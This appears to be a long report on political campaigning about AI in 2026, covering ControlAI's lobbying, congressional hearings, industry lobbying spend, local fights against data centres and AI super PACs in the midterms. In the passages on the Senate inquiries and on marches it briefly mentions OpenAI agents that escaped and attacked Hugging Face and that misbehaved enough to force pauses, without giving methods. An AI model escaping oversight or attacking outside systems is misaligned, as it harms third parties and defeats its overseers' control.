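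In the first months, one in three of the politicians who heard the request signed, and the rate later rose to about one in two. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues. She also credits outside events, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made harm from AI harder to ignore. The campaign can't separate these causes, so it is unclear how well the method would have worked in a year without such events.

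The British figures allow a rough comparison between meeting politicians and having supporters email them. ControlAI's subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. But the emails took the campaign very little effort, and some probably helped it get the meetings.

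In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in Washington briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI describes this kind of total as "over 100 members of Congress and staff". The description is accurate but easy to misread, because only about 3 per cent of members had been briefed personally. In Britain, by contrast, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. Briefing staff can still matter a great deal, since they advise members and draft bills.

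ControlAI also reports that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Summarising the organisation's results, Andrea (2026) gives an earlier count of 160,000 messages from 30,000 people in the United States and Britain. That is an average of more than five messages per person, so the number of worried constituents is much smaller than the number of messages. ControlAI publishes the number of US briefings and messages, but no count of US supporters like the British one.

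ControlAI focuses mainly on extinction rather than concentration of power. It says it does not support policies that fail to address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would block the most extreme route to power concentration if governments enforced it, but they could still use today's AI for surveillance.

### Whether signatures lead to laws

The best test would be to compare how signatories and similar politicians who had not signed later voted on an AI bill. The British campaign has not yet provided one. In March 2026, a supporter of the campaign, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Around 46 of the signatories sit in the House of Commons, so at most about a quarter of them put their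 names to the amendment, and the Commons had not considered it by May. (It would also give the government a switch of the kind that worries people who fear misuse by the powerful.)

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The most encouraging is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which started in 2005 and got 412 MPs to sign a motion in favour of a climate law. A bill appeared in the government's programme after 18 months and became law in 2008. But around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. Another climate campaign, Zero Hour, has 246 parliamentary supporters, nearly twice as many as ControlAI, and lgonza credits it with no law. Only the Big Ask has legislation among its listed results.

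Only 87 MPs backed the People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on European Union membership, but Britain held one in 2016. The campaign's supporters had unusual leverage, because 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum and 81 Conservative MPs were willing to defy their party over it. This suggests that the number of signatures matters less than whether party leaders have reason to fear the people who signed. Eight campaigns are too few to establish this, especially since lgonza chose well-known and relatively successful ones.

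American party leaders have even more say over which bills reach a vote, so an advocate could win over dozens of ordinary members and still be blocked. So far the leaders have shown little interest. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that leaders of both parties greeted a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "with a shrug". On 16 September, Obernolte and Trahan joined eight colleagues, including two Republicans besides Obernolte, in a letter urging the leadership to pass AI legislation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Three days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it.

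### Hearings and private briefings

Members of Congress hear about AI in hearings, where witnesses usually answer questions in public and on the record, and in briefings, which are often private and leave no transcript. Senators used both in 2023. In May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In September, another subcommittee held a hearing on the need for transparency in AI, and the same week, senators began a series of closed-door forums with technology leaders. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who warned that Congress had often written rules that favoured established companies. A House task force published a report in 2024. None of this led to a federal law on AI models, and Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that such groups never got beyond road maps and basic proposals.

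Many later hearings were about who should regulate AI rather than how it might affect power. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists documents from a September 2025 hearing on whether California or Washington should set the rules. In January 2026, members of the House Science Committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about plans for federal preemption. He gave few details, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Other hearings dealt with AI's effects on children. In September 2025, the parents of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer told a Senate subcommittee how their sons had died.

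Corporate power got more attention at a 2026 Senate hearing, where Sarah Myers West of AI Now warned that a lack of rules for the largest technology companies put the economy and national security at risk. She was the only panellist to criticise the industry, according to Legis1. SecurityWeek reported that the law professor Spencer Overton told members at a House subcommittee roundtable in April that voters were relying on them, rather than on companies, for protection. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would provide it. He feared that in ten years "the house is on fire", according to an article on Rep. Dave Min's official website.

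Executives can often choose a private meeting over a public one. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee behind closed doors in April about models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declined to testify at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June but later had a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. She suspected that Huang had been lobbying senators against bills on chip exports, but people who were not at the dinner cannot verify this.

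Critics of the industry also hold private meetings. On 16 September, Senator Bernie Sanders brought members of Congress together with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other invited speakers as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites NBC News, nobody testified under oath, and what is known about the meeting comes from people who spoke to reporters afterwards. Hinton spoke about losing control of AI rather than about people using it to take power. He told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year to act before AI that improves itself got out of control,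 and he proposed that the law require off switches for advanced models.

A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for AI, as PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. IAPP had reported before the briefing that Sanders was planning such a bill, so the briefing can't have given him the idea. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that could disempower humanity "including by overthrowing the federal government", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar said the danger could come from "the wrong humans" as well as from rogue AI.

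The rush of proposals in Congress had also begun a week before Hinton's visit, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. If so, few politicians had paid attention in April, when Tegmark and three other researchers spoke on a panel that Sanders livestreamed from the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) covered the event, where Sanders said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train. A frightening news story seems to have prompted action within days that years of meetings had not, though lawmakers who had already been briefed may have been quicker to take the story seriously.

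On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them, KSAT reported. The main topic was safety.

### The inquiries into AI companies

In an inquiry, officials decide what to ask, and some can force a company to answer. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Altman that a subcommittee he heads was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also wrote to Altman about the attack that day, according to Hindustan Times. Both asked about security and control. Hawley has long criticised large technology companies, but asking how OpenAI's agents escaped is different from asking how much power OpenAI should have.

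The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil demands, which work much like subpoenas, for information about safety incidents and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered the whole industry. These topics don't directly address the second question, though the FTC might seem better placed to ask it because it enforces competition law as well as protecting consumers. Privacy is the topic closest to misuse by the powerful, but a company's privacy policy mostly covers what it does with its customers' data, whereas the government would carry out the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

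### Industry lobbying

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain how the same three filings could produce a higher total. The watchdog may also have counted other spending, such as fees to outside lobbyists.

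Lobbying spending has grown fast on either count. By the watchdog's figures, the three companies spent 61 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it began lobbying, while Meta spent $5.1 million. The AI companies are now catching up with older technology firms. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million.

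The difference in staff is larger still. An American advocate quoted by García Martínez counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. ControlAI had fewer than two people in Washington, though many of the companies' lobbyists work on taxes, shipping or other matters unrelated to AI. The companies' leaders can also get appointments that campaigners can't. During a round of visits in June, Altman met Johnson, Sanders and the Democratic leaders of both chambers, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

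OpenAI told Congress in June that it supported mandatory review of models, and both it and Anthropic backed a relatively strict Illinois law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore goes too far when he says that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing shows which topics a company raised, but not which side it took or whether it got its way. Amba Kak of AI Now told the Financial Times that the companies want government support for their industry as much as they want to avoid regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

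The autumn filings covered children's online safety, chip exports, cybersecurity tests and the cost of electricity for data centres. They also included OpenAI's request for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which bears most directly on power concentration. This protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it would also relax one of the laws that stop the largest companies from acting together, which critics of Amodei's plan to slow down feared.

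AI companies lobbied Congress to stop states from regulating AI but failed, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. By June, some had changed their approach, and OpenAI was asking Congress to build on the state laws instead.

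## Local campaigns against data centres, and street protest

In 2025 and 2026, residents across the United States campaigned against data centres and stopped or delayed many of them. Town councils have rejected the AI industry's requests far more often than Congress has, but those requests were for permission to build. People protesting against the AI companies themselves have achieved much less, in large part because of whose approval the companies need.

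### Why a few hundred people can stop a data centre

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains a more powerful model, but to build a data centre it usually needs a zoning change, water, a power connection and often a tax break. Local authorities make most of the permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Opponents can therefore stop a project without a new law if they persuade a majority of a small local board to withhold approval.

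Local officials also face pressure from residents. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it a month later. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon project. After hours of public comment, officials in Brighton, Colorado, extended a planned six-month moratorium on data centres to a year. Council members said the turnout had influenced them, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*.

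The quickest win came in New Brunswick, New Jersey. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80, and the council voted unanimously to rule out data centres on the site and restore a planned park. The proposal had been public for less than two weeks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The project was small for a data centre, so the city gave up less than a town would by refusing a billion-dollar campus.

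A community's refusal doesn't always stop a data centre. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

### Menomonie, from secret agreement to new zoning

UA.News' *Menomonie, US, suspends $1.6 billion data center project* summarises an investigation by The Guardian into the project in Menomonie, Wisconsin, a city of about 17,000 people. In February 2024, two city officials signed non-disclosure agreements with Balloonist LLC, a company registered in Delaware. Most council members did not know which technology company was paying for the project. In April the council widened the local definition of warehousing to include buildings that store and process digital data, which cleared the way for a data centre. It is unclear whether members knew that one was planned.

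In March 2025, the council approved a preliminary agreement with Balloonist in a closed meeting. The planned 320-acre complex might use up to 75,000 gallons of water a day. Consultants promised as many as 1,000 temporary construction jobs and 50 to 75 permanent ones.

Residents learned of the plan that summer, when it came before an open council meeting. They worried about noise, the power grid and their private wells. After the council voted to annex the land and change its designation, they sent officials many appeals and organised protests. Mayor Randy Knaak then had Balloonist told that the project was not suitable for the city. In January 2026, the council unanimously repealed the warehousing definition and wrote separate rules for data centres, which require any developer to submit a new application.

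Residents took about half a year to stall a project that had been in preparation for more than a year. Knaak admitted that the non-disclosure agreements had been a mistake and that a city with so few staff lacked the experience for a project of this size. But the project is on hold rather than cancelled, and Balloonist can apply again.

Menomonie's opponents relied on appeals and protests, while others have started with a petition. In Prince George's County, Maryland, more than 20,000 people signed one against turning an abandoned shopping mall into a data centre, and the county paused all data centre permits, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*. (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".)

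### What counts as a stalled project

Advocates of public campaigning often cite more than 800 local groups in 49 states and $156 billion of projects stalled in 2025. Both figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, but they describe different dates. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives the $156 billion figure, and $152 billion in another paragraph, from when the groups covered 42 states. Its *Q1 2026* counted 833 groups at the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. By the summer there were 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The count more than doubled in one quarter and barely rose in the next, so some of the increase may have come from a more thorough search.

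"Stalled" combines two categories. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition, and as delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. In the tracker's first report, which covered the period up to March 2025, blocked projects came to $18 billion and delayed ones to $46 billion. Developers were therefore still pursuing more than two-thirds of the stalled projects by value. One of the delayed projects, in Powhatan County, Virginia, had already won approval by three votes to two.

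The $18 billion counted as "blocked" may overstate how much local opposition stopped. Almost four-fifths of it is a $14 billion plan in Arizona that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents complained about noise and tall buildings. In August, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a separate project, so it still counts the $14 billion as blocked.

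Other trackers count only cancellations. The research service Heatmap Pro found at least 25 in 2025 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026), about half of the 48 projects that Data Center Watch listed as blocked or delayed. Estimates of cancelled investment also differ. For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro put it at about $130 billion (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026), while the research firm Relae estimated $64 billion (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in those months, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

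Developers had not yet spent most of this money. Uptime Institute (2026) found that cancellations usually come while a developer is still acquiring land or seeking zoning. An expensive project can also fail for several reasons at once, and Data Center Watch itself warns against attributing every delay to local opposition. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies were expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The campaigns have clearly become more effective, whichever tracker one uses, but they have not stopped the boom in data centres.

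### Polls, ballots and two state pauses

In spring, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 49 per cent of respondents opposed new local data centres, 21 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent were neutral. A Gallup poll published in May found about seven in ten opposed. Annenberg's result is similar if neutral respondents are excluded, with 70 per cent opposed. By August, 75 per cent of respondents to a Heatmap Pro and Embold Research poll said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, Americans had been roughly split.

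On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings on large industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens had started more than half of the measures. It also reports that the technology industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, a figure from the campaign group Data Center Resistance.

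Many of the 40 measures fall short of a full ban, applying only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of power demand, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Some went much further. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported. The near-clean sweep also overstates how likely an average town would be to vote the same way, because towns where someone has already put a measure on the ballot are not typical.

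States have also begun to act. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Texas, which is known for being friendly to business, paused grid approvals in August. A grid pause differs from a zoning ban because it can leave a developer with land and local permits but no electricity. It may also encourage companies to build their own gas plants, which some were already doing. Neither pause is permanent. The Texas decision is weaker evidence of public pressure than a council vote at a crowded public meeting, because a state can have engineering reasons to stop connecting very large new users.

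### Marches against the AI companies

PauseAI, an international group, wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until they are safe. It campaigns mainly on the risk of human extinction. In February 2026 it held its biggest protest until then, a march in London that drew about 300 people, by one account. About as many people packed into the council meeting in New Brunswick that month.

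The New Brunswick council had the power to meet all of its crowd's demands that evening. The London marchers wanted an international pause, which nobody within their reach could grant because several governments would have to agree to it and then make companies comply. PauseAI's organisers called the turnout a major step forward, and a march can attract recruits and journalists even if it wins no concessions. But no frontier developer is known to have stopped work because of a march, and the pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 followed misbehaviour by its own agents.

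The subject of a protest matters too. In the British message trial, messages about environmental harm made people far more willing to act than messages about extinction did, so a march about water might have drawn a bigger crowd. But opponents of data centres also struggle when they campaign beyond the local level. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that more than 200 groups called for a nationwide moratorium in December 2025 and that Senator Sanders took up the idea. In July 2026, opponents staged 142 protests in 42 states over a single weekend. This was a far larger mobilisation than PauseAI has ever achieved, but Congress has not passed a moratorium.

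State governments are also hard to influence. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people between July and September, mostly about fights in Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Missouri. One participant compared contacting the state government to "shouting out to the void". Another had posted the attorney general's phone number on Facebook and was pleased to hear that the office was tired of the calls. Participants had much less effect on officials who did not depend on their town's votes than on local officials, even though their grievance was the same.

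### What the opponents are angry about

Data Center Watch found that opponents' motives were mostly local: higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Conservatives more often objected to tax breaks and liberals to environmental damage, but both groups worried about the power grid. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter told Capital B that when he knocked on doors in northern Florida before the midterms, people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills.

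Organisers do talk about corporate power. In New Brunswick, the activist Ben Dziobek cursed Big Tech in front of a cheering crowd. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes Rania Masri of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network as saying communities were being told to sacrifice their water, land and health "for Big Tech’s greed". In California, Nicole Ghio of the campaign group Food & Water Watch called the industry's vision a great future for a tech billionaire but not for "a regular American", according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). But these people speak for movements, and they have reason to connect a local fight to a bigger one.

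When Totoni and colleagues asked participants whom they were up against, the answers varied. Participants often named local and county officials first, and one called the local government a dictatorship. Others blamed the developers, the governor or neighbours who stood to make money. Big Tech seemed remote to many. One said it was "not really a player at the local level", and another called it too big a monster for the group to manage. A few looked beyond their own project to executives "hyping up this whole AI superintelligence". With 25 participants, the study can show the range of views but not how common each is.

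Fortune (2026) reported in June that 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Most Americans don't live near a data centre, so most opponents wouldn't either, even if living close to one made people much more hostile. The figure therefore doesn't show that the other 92 per cent object to AI or to Big Tech. Electricity prices can rise well beyond the neighbourhood, so some of them may be worried about their bills.

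These disputes do involve power, but in a more modest form than the warnings about AI describe. Menomonie's residents had discovered that officials were making plans with a company whose backer they couldn't name. Capital B links the campaigns to Black environmental activists' old demand for a meaningful say in whether polluters build near them at all. People who object to being shut out of a decision about a warehouse may well feel the same about decisions on AI. But campaigners don't need to believe that a company or president could use AI to seize power, and few of the people quoted mention anything like it.

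### Who gains when a town refuses

Blocking a site could limit the power of AI companies by limiting their computing power. The industry usually replies that somebody else will build the data centre. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argued that the building would go to Virginia or overseas, along with the jobs and tax revenue. More than 30 local governments in their state had declared temporary halts since February. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an industry-friendly coalition, compares data centres to railways and highways. Tract's second plan in Arizona shows that projects do move, but each refusal makes the next site harder to find, and statewide pauses make it harder still.

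Local opposition can defeat even the largest companies. Amazon dropped plans for four data centres on a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. It agreed to use most of the 122 acres for homes and shops instead, donate 25 acres to the county and put $5 million into a housing fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon could easily afford this defeat, but a smaller rival might not have survived it.

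Restrictions may even help companies that already have approval. State law often protects existing permits, and National Law Review expects owners of approved sites to face less competition and perhaps to charge higher rents. In an invented example, one company has approval for 5 gigawatts of data centres, and a challenger has 1 gigawatt approved and 4 awaiting a decision. If every council declares a moratorium but honours existing approvals, the challenger stays at a fifth of its rival's size instead of matching it. Start-ups that rent their computing power would pay more for it, often to cloud companies that critics already consider too powerful.

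A 25-megawatt cap is a partial answer because it allows ordinary data centres but blocks the enormous campuses that the biggest companies want. But it would also stop a challenger from building one. Widespread enough opposition could also slow the whole industry and give voters and courts more time to adapt, though at current spending levels the effect is probably small.

### Whether the campaigns can turn to AI itself

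The campaigns have taught many people how to organise. Many of the people Totoni and colleagues interviewed had never tried to influence local government before. They learned to file public records requests, coordinate in private Signal chats and work out where officials were actually making decisions. Some groups scheduled karaoke nights to keep members from burning out. All of this would be useful in a campaign about surveillance or the power of AI companies. The coalition is also unusually broad. Humans First, a conservative group, finished a national "Data Center Revolt" tour in October with three stops in California, where its allies on the issue included left-wing environmentalists.

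The industry has responded in part by questioning whether the movement is genuine. A developer in Utah claimed that opponents had been bused in, and some energy commentators say that national environmental funders pay for groups that look spontaneous. Outside money may well help some groups, but it doesn't explain the polls or the votes on 3 November.

Concessions look like a bigger threat to any wider movement. In October, Trump called for data centre companies to generate their own electricity and pay local communities a dividend. Meta has signed a power deal in Louisiana that the utility claims will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If such measures work, many people who joined because of their electricity bills may stop campaigning. The AI Policy Institute's poll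 suggested that quite a few opponents would accept data centres if they were regulated.

The organisers next plan to link local groups into statewide networks, because states set the tax breaks and can override councils. That would bring them closer to the officials who write AI laws, but most of their demands would still concern land, water and money. Candidates for Congress took up the issue in 2026, though Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concluded that it probably didn't change many votes. A better test of whether anger about data centres extends to how AI is used would be to follow the members of a group like Menomonie's for a year after their victory and count how many turn up when the subject is what AI companies or the government may do with the technology.

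## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

People in the AI industry could outspend almost anyone in a race for Congress. Two rival networks with AI industry money took part in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose largest donors are investors and OpenAI's president, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Together they spent at least $117 million, according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, though more than half of that amount was reported by Public First itself.

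A database of reported spending lists only $79 million from all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals probably also include state races, staff, and advertising about issues instead of candidates.

### How a super PAC can change policy

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but are barred from coordinating that spending with candidates. Corporations and very rich people have been a growing source of election money since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

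A super PAC can help elect candidates who share its donors' views or defeat those who don't, but neither changes many votes in Congress. Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next couple of years. She thought the super PAC networks mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

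Suppose 50 legislators are each thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack one of them. If she loses and the other 49 conclude that such a bill would end their careers, the super PAC has stopped 50 bills for the price of one campaign. It has stopped only one if they think she lost for some other reason, so every super PAC network has a reason to claim credit for results it may not have caused.

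Even unspent money can deter legislators if they believe it could be used against them. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The model comes from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted stricter rules for crypto, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

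### Who paid for the networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and reported raising $50.3 million that year, almost all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $12.5 million each, according to NOTUS.

The total the network raised is less clear. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the network announced more than $140 million in April 2026, and *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million. But Bloomberg found at least $54 million of spending, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Together, these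 come to about $75 million. The larger figures may include pledges that were never paid, or money for an advocacy arm that discloses less than a super PAC does.

Most of the money went to two affiliates, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. A third, Building the Future, started running advertisements in mid-October in support of data centres, according to Tech Influence Watch, the database White runs. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they paid. It claimed that more than 90 per cent of their spending had gone through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

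Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. The group discloses more about its spending than about its donors, whom its non-profit arm, Public First Action, doesn't have to name. According to Koltai's figures, Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

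Anthropic disclosed that it had given Public First Action $40 million. It barred the group from spending the money on elections, so calling Public First's campaign "Anthropic-funded" is too simple. But the restriction may matter less than it seems, because a large donation for public education leaves a group free to spend its other donors' money on campaigns. In the spring, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that nobody had disclosed where the super PACs' money came from. Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself, and Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

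The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, disagree less about policy than their fight suggests. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. They differ most over state AI laws. Leading the Future wants to replace these with a single national standard, while Public First opposes stopping states from regulating AI unless there are adequate federal safeguards.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. If that is accurate, it is closer to a popular campaign than either of the other two networks. It is also much smaller. White lists it in only one House race, where it spent $612,000.

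The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which supported pro-regulation candidates, and Meta paid for super PACs in Texas and California. The Next Web (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, which wants less regulation, pledged around $100 million.

### What the advertisements talked about

Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future had backed both a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican whom it called a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

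American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for that Texas Republican, Chris Gober, before his primary in March. The advertisement's closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

Leading the Future may have left its position on AI out of its advertisements because it knew the position was unpopular, but that wouldn't explain why Public First often left out its own popular policies. Perhaps both networks' consultants thought most voters cared too little about AI. That would fit a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Whatever the reason, a vote for a candidate after an advertisement about Trump can't be counted as a vote about AI.

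In the New York primary, an early advertisement against Alex Bores attacked state AI laws as a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. Later, three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about him, according to Fortune (2026). In the first, Think Big accused him of being "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In another, from his supporters, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC paid for by Trump's biggest donors to destroy Bores.

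Both of these advertisements were about power in the sense of rich people and companies buying political influence, not replacing officials with software or spying on citizens. The robotic voice was still one of the few attempts to use the industry's power as a campaign message, but no one has published a test of whether it persuaded anyone.

### The New York primary

Bores, a 35-year-old state assembly member who once worked for the data company Palantir, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

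Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a figure of $19 million for spending supporting the candidate, which includes money from other groups in favour of AI safety.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, on 23 June. Lasher had 39 per cent of the vote and Bores had 35 per cent when the Associated Press called the race. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10 per cent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

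Leading the Future got the result it paid for, but the margin was about four points, and its advertisements were one of several things that could have decided the race. Lasher was already the favourite. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul supported him, and he had once been Hochul's policy director, as Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* reported. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. Much of the campaign was also about Israel, which particularly interests voters in the most heavily Jewish district in the country.

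Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that the attacks helped Bores. He says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also points out that the network did not celebrate the loss, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Asked about the result, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing supporters of a national framework.

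Calvin's account is plausible but incomplete. Early polls usually have many undecided voters, so a serious candidate can rise far in the polls without any backlash. Bores also had at least $15 million of advertising supporting him. The attacks may have attracted that money and so helped him indirectly, but no one can determine how many votes he would have won if both networks had stayed out of the race.

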